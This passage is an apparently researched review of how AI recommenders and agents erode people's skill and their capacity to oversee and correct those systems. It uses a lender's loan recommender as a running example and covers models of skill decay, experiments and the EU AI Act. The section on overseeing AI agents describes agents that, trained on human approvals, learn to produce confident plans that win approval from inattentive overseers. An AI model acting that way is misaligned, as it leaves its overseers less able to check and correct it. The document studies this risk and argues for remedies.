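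An organization can also lose a skill through turnover, even if none of its people forget it. Suppose a lender has twenty officers who can all judge a boatyard, a tenth of them leave each year, and new hires never learn because the recommender does the work. About twelve of the original officers will remain after five years and seven after ten. If new hires learned the skill within two years, as they might have before the recommender arrived, at least sixteen of the twenty officers would have it at any time. A study that tested only the officers who stayed would find no loss. The decline would be much faster if the lender used the time it saved to cut jobs.

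The loss can also damage the recommender. The University of Passau's *The AI knowledge trap* describes a theory by Gerlach and Lange (2026) in which organizations get caught in a cycle of using a machine-learning model and repairing it. At the lender, the cycle might run like this:

1. The recommender takes over the assessment of applications. Officers draw on their own knowledge less, so they gradually forget it, and some leave.
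2. New officers learn less than their predecessors did, because they no longer do the work that taught it.
3. The world changes. Boatyards start repairing boats through the winter, for instance, so a winter loss that used to be harmless is now a sign of trouble. The recommender's training data are out of date.
4. The lender has to repair the recommender. Somebody must choose new training data, check which variables still matter and decide whether its surprising predictions are mistakes. Fewer people at the lender can now do this, so they do it less well.
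5. Officers absorb the outdated recommender's errors as though they were facts about boatyards. The next repair then starts from even less knowledge.

Bauer and colleagues similarly argue that when conditions change, an organization may need skilled people to make the decisions until it has enough new data to retrain the system.

Gerlach and Lange base their theory on earlier research and present no new data, so they explain how such a decline could happen but don't show that it does. How much the decline would matter depends largely on how much human judgment is needed to correct the recommender. Repayment records will reveal bad loans without an officer's help, so expertise matters more for finding sound businesses that the recommender wrongly declined. Gerlach and Lange also accept that a model can preserve experience that would otherwise be lost when people retire. A lender that was going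 to lose its boatyard expert anyway may be better off with a model trained on that person's decisions than without one.

The lender might need only one officer who understands boatyards, rather than twenty, if colleagues know who knows what and send that officer the right files. Anderson, Figge and Lewis simulated how AI affects this shared knowledge in software teams over five years, according to the McCombs School of Business' *AI*. With AI, the simulated teams became up to 12.5 times as productive, but their productivity began to fall after six months. Three years later, they were only three times as productive as at the start.

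The reason was that AI helped people get better at their own jobs, and they became so specialized that they lost track of what their colleagues were doing. After five weeks, the teams were forgetting shared knowledge faster than they were building it. At the lender, each officer might learn a lot about one type of business while nobody remembered that a colleague in another branch used to run a boatyard.

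These numbers come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions, so they don't predict what will happen to a real team. They also make a weak case against AI, since even after the decline the simulated teams were far more productive than when they started. But they suggest that testing officers one at a time could miss part of the loss.

### Whether better skills replace the old ones

Van de Sande and colleagues argue, in the context of colonoscopy, that losing a skill is not a problem if people no longer need it and learn something more useful instead. They call this skill reallocation. A doctor who leaves some of the work of spotting growths to the AI can concentrate on examining the whole bowel and deciding which growths matter. At the lender, officers who spent less time on bank statements could visit more boatyards and might come to understand them better. But van de Sande and colleagues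 add that organizations must preserve the skills people need when the system is missing, working badly or misleading them.

Calculators are the usual precedent. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews of classroom research, covering 79 and 54 studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills, including problem-solving. They also cite a review of 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That may be partly because healthier people are more likely to use technology, but the finding doesn't support a general rule that useful tools make people worse at thinking.

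The calculator studies show that premise 4 can't be true of every tool, but recommenders differ from calculators in relevant ways. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so students don't need to be able to overrule it. Students also have to decide what to calculate, which is often the hard part of a problem, and a teacher usually checks whether they understand. A loan recommender does the hard part itself and is sometimes wrong. Margondai and colleagues consider a similar argument, that generative AI takes over the thinking rather than just storage and calculation, but regard it as a hypothesis with limited support so far.

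Evidence from workplaces is mixed. In Bauer and colleagues' review of older research, one study found that business software in Egypt did not deskill employees, because they recognized that the software depended on their knowledge. Another found that people using a knowledge-management system learned different things rather than less. In a survey of programmers, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) found that people who work with AI read less documentation and learn fewer programming languages, or learn them more superficially. It suggests that they are getting better at designing software and directing AI agents instead. But these findings rely on programmers' own accounts of their work, and the study leaves unclear what they are learning beyond how to work with the AI.

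The most valuable new skill for the lender would be knowing when the recommender is likely to be wrong. An officer who doesn't remember why boatyards lose money in winter might still have noticed that the recommender is unreliable on seasonal businesses, and send those files to someone who knows more. The lender would then keep much of its ability to correct mistakes, even if most officers could no longer assess a boatyard themselves.

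After 30 decisions with the predictor, participants in Bauer and colleagues' study were worse at catching its errors than when they began, even though they saw the right answer every time. Loan officers might do better over several years, especially if the lender showed them where the recommender had failed.

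## Whether lost capacity can be rebuilt

According to premise 6, an organization that has lost the capacity to correct its recommender will struggle to regain it. If the lender switched its recommender off after ten years, its officers might relearn how to assess a boatyard within months, or they might find nobody left to teach them. The lender might also never switch the recommender off, because the first years without it would cost too much. Theorists have modeled all three outcomes, but there is very little evidence about which to expect.

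### A point of no return

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models a stock of "adaptive capacity", the ability to diagnose unfamiliar problems and find new ways of working. This is broader than the capacity to correct a recommender, but people maintain it in much the same way. Let *z* be this capacity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *s* be the amount of exploration people do, such as diagnosing cases independently, generating alternatives and testing them. Capacity changes over time at the rate

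d*z*/d*t* = *ηsz*ᵞ(1 − *z*) − *ρ*(1 − *s*)*z*.

The first term is growth. People build capacity by exploring, and *η* sets how much they gain from it. The factor 1 − *z* slows growth as capacity nears its maximum, and *z*ᵞ makes growth depend on how much capacity already exists. The second term is decay. Its speed depends on *ρ*, and it is faster when people explore less. AI use, *a*, also runs from 0 to 1 and reduces exploration: *s* = *s*₀ − *αa*, where *s*₀ is the amount of exploration without AI and *α* is the amount that each unit of AI use displaces.

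Capacity is harder to rebuild from a low base when *γ* is greater than 1. Battu assumes that it is, because a weak capability is hard to restore without mentors, working routines and institutional memory. If *γ* is 2, the same exploration builds about 14 times as much capacity when *z* is 0.5 as when it is 0.1. For example, a new officer working through an odd file at a lender with several boatyard experts can ask one of them why the figures look strange, but may learn almost nothing from the same file at a lender with none.

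Battu illustrates the model with *η* = 4, *ρ* = 1, *γ* = 2, *s*₀ = 0.85 and *α* = 0.6. Growth and decay balance when *z*(1 − *z*) = *ρ*(1 − *s*)/(*ηs*). Without AI, the right-hand side is 0.15/3.4, or 0.044, and the equation has two solutions, 0.954 and 0.046. The higher one is stable, so capacity returns to it after a small disturbance. If capacity falls below the lower one, it decays faster than people can rebuild it and does not recover.

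| AI use | Exploration | Stable level of capacity | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.954 | 0.046 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.878 | 0.122 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.713 | 0.287 |
| 0.583 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| More than 0.583 | Less than 0.50 | None above zero | None: capacity always falls to zero |

The two levels meet when AI use reaches 0.583, because *z*(1 − *z*) cannot exceed 0.25. Above that level of use, no amount of starting capacity is enough.

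Suppose heavy reliance on AI has reduced the lender's capacity to 0.2. If the lender stops using AI, its capacity will climb back to 0.954. If it only cuts its AI use to 0.5, its capacity will keep falling to zero, even though a lender that had never used AI more heavily than this could have stayed at 0.713. Recovery fails after a lender stops using AI only if almost all its capacity is gone, but it can fail with more than a quarter left if the lender only cuts back.

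A temporary halt in AI use could therefore restore capacity when a permanent reduction would not. Once capacity has passed 0.287, the lender can return to an AI use of 0.5 and its capacity will still rise to 0.713. The model has no natural unit of time, but suppose capacity would halve in a year if all exploration stopped. If a lender started with a capacity of 0.954 and used AI as much as possible, its capacity would fall below 0.287 after about three years and below 0.046 after about seven. At a capacity of 0.2, it would need to stop using AI for a little over a year before it could safely resume. Recovery can become too slow to be useful long before it becomes impossible, since climbing from 0.1 to 0.8 without AI would take about seven and a half years.

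The lender may not notice the loss in the meantime, because capacity matters most when a routine has become outdated. In Battu's model, an organization escapes such a routine at a rate roughly proportional to exp(−*B*/*z*), where *z* is capacity and *B* measures how hard it is to switch. A fall in capacity from 0.954 to 0.713 cuts that rate by 30% if *B* is 1 and by 65% if *B* is 3. Officers might decide familiar applications as well as ever until boatyards start working through the winter and the lender needs a new way to judge them.

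Battu chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not calibrate them to data. The result also depends heavily on *γ*. If *γ* were 1, with everything else unchanged, even maximum AI use would leave the lender with a capacity of 0.25, and capacity would recover from any level above zero once the lender stopped using AI. Battu gives plausible reasons for a higher *γ* but doesn't measure it.

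The sign of *α* matters just as much. An AI system that suggests competing explanations, or makes them easier to test, could lead people to explore more, which would make *α* negative. If *α* were −0.2, an AI use of 0.5 would raise the stable level from 0.954 to 0.987 and lower the point of no return from 0.046 to 0.013.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) presents a second model with a threshold, but overstates how permanent the loss would be. The model assumes that people learn more slowly the less they know, and delegate more as AI outperforms them. The paper estimates that someone who had lost all capability would need about 100/*L* units of time to recover, where *L* is the learning rate. But learning in the model speeds up as capability returns, so a person who stopped delegating completely would regain half their capability in about 4.6/*L*. The dependence lasts mainly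 because people in the model keep delegating. The main empirical test is also weak, because it fits the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, which much else affects, and uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation.

### When people could recover but don't

Reliance on AI can be hard to reverse even if skill is no harder to rebuild from a low level than from a higher one. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who each work either with AI or unaided. Their skill grows with unaided practice and fades with reliance on AI. They occasionally compare their results with a colleague's and tend to copy whoever is doing better.

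In Lambiotte's model, an expert's unaided work is worth 1 and AI-assisted work is worth *b*. A group of experts takes up AI only if *b* is greater than 1. With the default values, a group that already relies on AI goes back to unaided work only if *b* falls below 0.32. Between these two thresholds, experts continue to work unaided and groups that rely on AI continue to rely on it. Those groups don't go back because someone who gives up AI has little skill at first and gets poor results, so colleagues see no reason to follow, and the person may well return to AI before becoming good enough to copy.

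The threshold for going back depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forget. Doubling the speed of relearning raises this threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. Faster forgetting makes it easier for the group to become dependent. When *b* is 0.6, quadrupling the speed of forgetting lowers the share of AI users at which this typically happens from 71% to 48%.

A temporary advantage can also have a lasting effect. Lambiotte temporarily raised *b* from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, then lowered it. People kept relying on AI if the advantage had lasted about sixteen times the average interval between their decisions, or about four months if they reconsidered once a week.

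Whether a group recovers also depends on who still has the skill. Lambiotte simulated groups with the same average skill, in which 70% of people used AI. Some groups returned to unaided work, while in others everyone ended up using AI. The skill of people who still worked unaided had about three times as much influence on the outcome as the skill of AI users, which was already fading. A lender may therefore be more likely to rebuild lost skill if a few loan officers still assess files by hand than if the same amount of skill is spread among officers who no longer use it. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) likewise finds that small initial differences in skill or reliance on AI can lead to different long-run outcomes when people adjust their reliance to the results they see.

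### Why managers may accept the loss

People in Lambiotte's model don't look ahead, but foresight may not prevent the loss. In *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026), a manager who knows exactly how AI use will affect a worker's skill may still choose to let that skill decline.

In the simplest case, AI helps skilled and unskilled workers equally. The worker's skill, *S*, starts at its maximum of 1, and *u* is the share of the work done with AI. Output is *S* + *vu* − *u*², where *v* measures how useful the AI is. Skill changes at a rate of 0.3(1 − *u* − *S*) a year, so it moves toward 1 − *u*. If *v* is 1 and the manager discounts the future at 10% a year, the best choice is to use AI for an eighth of the work.

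Output jumps from 1 to 1.109 when the worker adopts the tool, then declines as the worker's skill fades. It drops below 1 after about seven years and settles at 0.984. At a 10% discount rate, adopting the tool is still the right decision for the manager, because the early gains are worth more than the small permanent loss that follows.

In this model, lost skill can always be rebuilt. If the worker stops using AI, half of it returns in 2.3 years. But output would immediately drop from 0.984 to 0.875 and take about seven years to recover, so a manager who had good reason to adopt the tool also has good reason to keep it.

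Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases where workers end up worse off over their careers than if the organization had never adopted AI. Workers who choose their own level of AI use never fall into it. The trap arises when a manager chooses for them and cares less about the future, or ignores the value of the workers' skill outside the job. In one example, a manager who expects to stay three years uses AI for 26% of the work and leaves the worker with a skill of 0.75. A worker planning a ten-year career would have chosen 14% and kept a skill of 0.86. The same conflict can arise between a branch manager about to leave and the lender's long-term owners.

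In Caosun and Aral's model, new staff are the most vulnerable when AI replaces skill instead of making it more useful. They gain most from the tool, so they use it most and learn least. In one example, workers who start with less than about a third of their potential skill eventually lose all of it, while those who start above that level reach their full potential. But the model assumes that AI use always reduces skill, and leaves out new skills people might gain from using it.

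*The Capability Transfer* extends this model to a firm with junior and senior staff. Juniors become senior only by practicing unaided on work that AI can't do well, and 5% of seniors retire each year. In the main scenario, juniors delegate so much that by 2035 the firm produces new seniors at 36% of the original rate. It loses no output until 2032, when it starts to run short of seniors. By 2035, an average junior would need about nine years of unaided practice to become senior, up from about five before AI.

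| Scenario | Share of the firm's work lost by 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario, with managers who look about three years ahead | 1.5% | 9.1% |
| Managers look about ten years ahead | 0.8% | 5.7% |
| Management requires AI for at least 90% of the work | 8.4% | 23.0% |
| Juniors do a fifth of the work AI can't do, unaided | 4.1% | 4.7% |

Longer horizons reduce the loss, but more than half of it remains. The exact dates and percentages deserve little weight, because the model assumes values for several things nobody has measured, such as how quickly vendors' systems will learn to do senior work. It also assumes that seniors never lose skill themselves, so it probably underestimates the losses. The model's most useful result is that the firm stops training enough people years before its output suffers, and by then replacing them takes most of a decade.

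### Quick recovery in the laboratory

Short experiments have had more hopeful results. In Bauer and colleagues' experiment, participants who lost their predictor mostly caught up within six simulations. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which people had to find the root cause of a problem. Participants who had used AI did no worse on follow-up questions without it, and those with less education did modestly better than similar people who had worked without AI.

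Other results are less encouraging. In the puzzle study by Wu and colleagues, people who had asked for hints later placed 3.42 objects a minute without them, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. However, people who found the puzzles harder may have asked more often. In a study described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), people checked claims with AI over several weeks, and their accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI declined from week to week.

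Quick recovery after an hour of AI use doesn't count against premise 6, because every model described above predicts it. In Battu's model, an hour of AI use would leave capacity far above the point of no return. Battu attributes that point to the loss of mentors, which experiments on individuals can't properly test because laboratory participants have no mentors to lose. A lender, for example, may find it hard to rebuild a skill because everyone who could teach it has left.

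Battu proposes a better experiment, in which groups end up with the same level of AI use but reach it in different ways. A large lender could run a version of it by dividing its branches at random into three groups:

- One group goes straight to moderate use of the recommender.
- Another uses it heavily for a year, then cuts back to moderate use.
- A third uses it heavily for four years before cutting back.

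Once all the branches are at the same level, researchers would test officers on unfamiliar cases without the recommender and repeat the test every six months. If all three groups did equally well, past use wouldn't matter. If the heavy users did worse at first but caught up, the loss would be temporary, as in Caosun and Aral's model. If branches with four years of heavy use fell further behind while those with one year caught up, that would be good evidence of a point of no return. The lender could then retrain a random half of the struggling branches to see whether they recovered and kept improving after the training ended.

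Such an experiment would take at least five years, and the lender would have to risk damaging some of its branches. AI outages could provide weaker evidence sooner. Caosun and Aral suggest comparing how workers perform when they lose access to AI with how they performed before they had it, or with colleagues who rely on it less. An outage can show whether people have lost skill, but it usually ends too soon to show whether they can regain it.

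### Diagnosis before the recommendation

If the lender can't be sure of rebuilding its capacity, it has more reason to prevent the loss. In Battu's model, redesigning a system to displace half as much exploration has the same effect on capacity as halving its use. At an AI use of 0.5, either change raises the stable level of capacity from 0.713 to 0.878, but redesign does so without reducing the lender's use of the recommender.

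One way to do this is to ask people for their own diagnosis before showing them the recommendation. At the lender, an officer would note what seems unusual about the boatyard and write down a provisional decision before seeing the system's. Caosun and Aral give the similar example of junior lawyers who draft their own analysis before seeing the AI's, and expect this design to reduce output somewhat in the short run but make results depend more on expertise.

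Evidence from schools suggests that the design of an AI tool can greatly affect how well people later perform without it. *The Capability Transfer* recounts an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to an AI model did 48% better than a control group on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Students who used a version of the same model that withheld solutions and prompted them to do their own work did 127% better than the control group in practice and about as well on the exam.

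*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a similar result for feedback that encouraged people to think about how they were using AI. People who received the feedback delegated fewer answers, and their unaided scores were close to, but no better than, those of people who had never had AI. The paper adds that earlier experiments with assistants that ask guiding questions or withhold answers also prevented losses without producing gains. In Battu's terms, these designs seem to bring *α* close to zero, which would protect existing capacity, but the results don't show that AI can increase it.

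*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a study suggesting that people can gain skill by practicing with AI. People who practiced writing cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples put in less effort, yet later wrote better letters unaided than people who had received personal feedback from human editors. Learning from a good example may be easier in writing, where the reader can see what makes it good, than in lending, where a recommendation may come without reasons.

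### Interfaces that prompt thought

Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested whether an interface that makes people plan still affects them after they stop using it. They asked 297 workers to write two business briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half used an interface that prompted them to specify their message, reader and goal, and then break the task into parts, before the AI wrote a draft. The others used an ordinary chat window, which everyone used for the second brief.

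| | Planning interface for the first brief | Ordinary window throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Time on second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Recalled the first topic three days later | 65% | 46% |
| Recalled the second topic three days later | 54% | 38% |
| Mental load during first brief (1 to 10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |

People who had used the planning interface wrote better briefs both times, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. On a four-point scale, an AI judge put it at less than 0.1 for each brief, while human raters, who scored about a fifth of the briefs, put it at more than 0.4. People who had used the interface also gave the AI clearer instructions for the second brief, so they seem to have learned something about planning. The recall figures are less reliable because only 159 people answered the follow-up survey.

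But everyone wrote the second brief with AI, so the experiment measured how well people could direct an AI system, not how well they could work without one. Many also continued to delegate as much as they could. For the second brief, 37% of those who had used the planning interface copied large parts of the task's wording into their instructions, compared with 44% of the others. At the lender, a similar interface might help officers ask the recommender better questions, but it might not help them recognize a bad answer.

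Such designs may also be hard to sell. Participants rated the AI as less helpful with the planning interface, even though they did better work, so a vendor that judged the interface by its ratings would probably remove it. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers rely too heavily on users' immediate satisfaction when training AI systems, and so neglect long-term effects such as loss of skill.

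### Practice and apprenticeship

An organization can also reserve some work for people to do unaided. In simulations by Park and colleagues, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more capability than the baseline scenario. Their model has weak empirical support, but the staffing the lender would need is easy to estimate. At the review times assumed earlier, the lender would need one officer to sign off on the year's 10,000 files, or 17 to review them all. Reviewing 2,000 unaided and signing off on the rest would take about four. Reviewing 500 unaided would take less than one extra officer.

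Officers would learn more from these reviews if they could find out whether they were right. The lender could mix in files on old loans whose outcomes it knows, which would also give it a rough measure of how well officers judge loans unaided. But these files would not cover businesses that the lender turned away.

New officers need more than occasional practice, because they have no earlier skill to maintain. Caosun and Aral suggest teaching them the whole job before they start using AI. *The Capability Transfer* proposes giving juniors some of the hardest work, since AI already does the easier tasks that used to train them. In its model, assigning juniors a fifth of the work that AI can't do raises the rate at which they become senior from 36% to 59% of the original level. Juniors do this work less well, so the firm loses more output in 2035 than it does in the main scenario, but it loses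 only about half as much in 2050.

A manager who expects to leave within three years has little reason to accept that trade. Caosun and Aral suggest tying part of managers' pay to how their staff's skills develop over several years. Some companies may already see the need to invest in their staff's skills. According to *The Capability Transfer*, IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure a supply of future senior staff.

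If the lender has already lost most of its capacity, the best way to retrain people depends on whether there is a point of no return. Suppose ten branches each have a capacity of 0.1 and keep their AI use at 0.5, and the lender can afford enough training to add 0.5 in total. In Battu's model, spreading the training evenly would raise every branch to 0.15, but they would then sink back toward zero. Concentrating it on two branches would raise those two to 0.35, and they would then rise to 0.713 without further training. Their staff might then be able to teach the other eight.

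## When human oversight is meaningful

According to premise 5, correcting a recommender takes both alternatives and skill. Whether this is true depends on what oversight needs to work, and most laws that call for "meaningful" or "effective" oversight don't define those terms.

### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. In their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

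- Causal power: they can make a relevant change to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, including when there is a risk and what would reduce it.
- Self-control: they can decide on an action and follow through, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk.

What a person needs for meaningful oversight depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions committee may only need the ability to disregard a system's ranking of applicants.

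The table applies the conditions to the boatyard whose winter losses led the recommender to propose a refusal.

| Condition | What the loan officer needs | Abilities it supports | Effect of erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Knowledge that boatyards lose money in winter and could repay in summer | Noticing, diagnosing, proposing | Direct |
| Causal power | Authority to make the loan anyway | Acting | Indirect |
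| Self-control | Enough attention, by the fortieth file of the day, to check which months the statements cover | Mainly noticing | Small, unless inattention becomes a habit |
| Fitting intentions | More concern for a good decision than for the number of files closed | Mainly acting | Small |

Erosion therefore mainly weakens epistemic access, but this one condition supports three of the four abilities. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition, though they doubt that anyone could be effective without it.

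Erosion can also weaken causal power. The officer may have the right to switch the recommender off, but one officer reviewing every file in full can get through fewer than 600 of the 10,000 applications a year. Sterz and colleagues distinguish options that only seem to make a difference, such as pressing a broken stop button, from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line. Switching off the recommender is a real option, but if the lender has let its other officers go, it may be too unattractive for anyone to use.

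The four conditions also suggest that premise 5 is too strong as a general rule. A worker who sees a robot arm swinging toward a colleague can hit the stop button without knowing what is wrong with the robot or how it should have moved. Stopping is safe, so the worker needs no alternative and very little skill. Lending has no safe default, because refusing everyone would hurt sound businesses and approving everyone would ruin the lender. Premise 5 is more plausible for decisions like lending, where every option can do harm.

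Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. A loan officer who no longer understands boatyards lacks epistemic access, so on this account isn't morally responsible for the refusal, despite having signed it. The lender may be, since it chose the arrangement. Overseers seem to see their own role in a similar way. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with causing the crash than overseers who had one.

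### Attention and automation bias

People can also fail to use knowledge they still have. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, as when an officer refuses the boatyard on the recommender's advice although the statements in the file plainly run from November to January. It also leads to errors of omission, as when an officer overlooks signs of fraud because the recommender did not flag them. Both errors can occur without any erosion of knowledge, because the officer could have understood the evidence by looking at it.

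Reliable recommenders make this bias more likely. If the lender's system is wrong about one file in a hundred, an officer who signs forty a day will meet a wrong recommendation about once every two and a half days. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system is this reliable. If nothing bad happens for a while, the officer may develop what psychologists call learned carelessness. Once inattention becomes a habit, it could start to erode the lender's capacity to correct wrong decisions.

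HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes a field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested how the quality of an AI system affects the people who use it. Each of 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Some worked alone, and others had an AI system that was about 75%, 85% or 99% accurate. Those with a system knew which kind they had. Recruiters with the 75% system did better than those with the 85% system because they spent longer on each application, checked the AI's claims and learned its weaknesses. Recruiters with the 85% system worked faster and delegated more.

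In a batch of 44 résumés, the 75% system would be wrong about 11 times and the 85% system about 7 times, so the recruiters' extra care with the 75% system more than made up for its four additional errors. Extra care can't make up the difference indefinitely as systems improve, because a recruiter who blindly followed the 99% system would make less than one mistake in 44, leaving almost no errors for care to prevent.

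The experiment measured recruiters' effort but not any lasting loss of capacity, so those who relaxed with a good system might have become careful again as soon as they got a bad one. But it suggests how people learn when to distrust a system. In Bauer and colleagues' investment experiment, participants who happened to see an early mistake also later overrode the predictor more often than the others.

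Confidence may matter as much as accuracy. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. The workers also said their thinking had shifted from gathering information and doing the task to checking and adapting the AI's output.

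The survey relies on people's own accounts of how much they think, and those who think less may report this less accurately. It also can't show which came first. Still, the pattern suggests that inattention and lost skill could reinforce each other. An officer who gets out of practice may become less sure of their own judgment, and so check less and get even less practice.

### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

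The best evidence that people can resist a recommender's mistakes comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored the predicted risk to the children in each case from 1 to 20. It labeled the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, which workers could drop only with a supervisor's approval.

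The county later discovered that some of the tool's inputs had been wrong, often because a database returned zeros instead of real values. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done up to December 2017.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases labeled as mandatory, but only 57% of those labeled by mistake. They did better when the tool underestimated the risk. Among cases shown with scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the cases in this range that they investigated, the county provided services to the family in more than half of the underestimated cases and 15% of the others. In cases that should have carried the mandatory label, the score shown made almost no difference to whether workers investigated,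 even when it was more than twelve points too low.

The workers paid some attention to the tool. Before it arrived, they had investigated 58% of the cases that it would have labeled as mandatory, and afterward they investigated 71%. But they still investigated more than half of the cases with a mistaken label, and they showed a clear tendency to resist overly high scores only in the top range. The corrected score is also only a prediction, so departing from it isn't always a mistake. These findings don't establish whether overrides improve decisions overall.

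The screeners seem to have done something simpler than premise 5 assumes. They listened to the call, looked at the family's records and reached their own view, which was often right when the score was wrong. They may not have known that the score was wrong, and they apparently never identified the glitch. An organization can therefore correct many individual decisions without diagnosing the fault, if its people assess cases independently, but it will have to keep correcting them until someone repairs the system.

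De-Arteaga and colleagues think it probably helped that the workers could still see the original records and had learned to assess calls before the tool existed. They ask whether people hired later would do as well. The study covers only the tool's first seventeen months, so it shows that experienced staff could correct a new recommender, but not whether they kept that ability. If premises 4 and 6 are correct, an organization will lose the kind of training these workers had before the tool.

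### Overseeing AI agents

The Allegheny screeners had one number to compare with one case. An AI agent, which carries out a series of steps by itself, gives its overseer much more to follow. At the lender, an agent might collect the boatyard's statements, calculate its ratios, set an interest rate and write to the owner, pausing now and then for an officer's approval. If it collected only the winter statements at the start, it would carry out every later step correctly but with the wrong figures. Passi and Singh (2026) warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that small mistakes by agents can spread through a workflow in this way.

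*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer." Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's plan, its choice of tools and the possible consequences of each action. The agent produces all this faster than anyone can read it. After enough approval requests, people stop looking closely at what they approve. They also do less of the underlying work, so they gradually lose the knowledge they would need to step in.

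Mitchell and colleagues add that the agent may change in response. Tired officers tend to approve plans that are short, fluent and confident. If the vendor counts approvals as successes when it trains the next version, the agent will produce more such plans, and officers will find even less to question. Gerlach and Lange's theory of the knowledge trap also describes people and a system making each other worse, but in their theory the system goes out of date, whereas here it gets better at winning approval.

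Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several remedies together. Some are familiar, such as regular unaided practice and asking officers for their own view first. They also suggest changes to the way the agent and its overseers work:

- The lender could let the agent take minor steps freely, so that it asks for approval only when a decision needs human judgment.
- The agent could finish a batch of related steps before asking for a review, so that officers can judge them together.
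- The lender could make sure that whoever checks a loan doesn't earn a bonus when it goes through.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer three likely objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorize while it is still working. The second is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but note that people rarely study explanations closely and may trust a system more because it offers them. The third is that better-aligned AI won't need much oversight. They reply that much alignment training depends on human approval, which is a poor guide if the people giving it have stopped checking.

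These replies are reasonable, but "oversight degrades the overseer" overstates the case. Skill fades because people stop doing the work, and a person can oversee a system while still doing the work. The Allegheny screeners oversaw a recommender for well over a year while still assessing every call. Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include unassisted practice, which would be pointless if overseeing a system were harmful in itself. Much of their evidence also concerns fatigue, poor attention and self-reported experience, which may improve after a week's rest. Their warning is most convincing for agents that work too fast for anyone to form an independent view, because the overseer must then either approve blindly or give up most of the time the agent saves.

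### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the best-known attempt to make oversight a legal duty. It places the heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk, and distinguishes the providers that develop AI systems from the deployers that use them. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

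- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds a duty for deployers, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

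Sterz and colleagues find that these provisions cover causal power, epistemic access and self-control reasonably well but barely address intentions. They also regard the list in Article 14 as a rather loose collection. It singles out automation bias, although exhaustion, poor motivation and other biases can do similar damage, and it mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. The omission of input could matter in the boatyard case, where an officer might correctly interpret the recommender's output as a high predicted chance of default and still not realize that the prediction rests on three winter months.

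The Act would cover only some of the lender's work. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons, so it would probably cover an application from a boatyard owned by a sole trader but not from one that is a limited company. The same officer could therefore have a legal duty to oversee the recommender properly for only some applications.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists separately, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, explains that the technical standards companies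 would use to comply were late, as were the national bodies that would supervise those companies.

The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. But according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission can now limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, for some AI systems in products where other EU law protects people at least as well.

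### Whether the law requires skill to last

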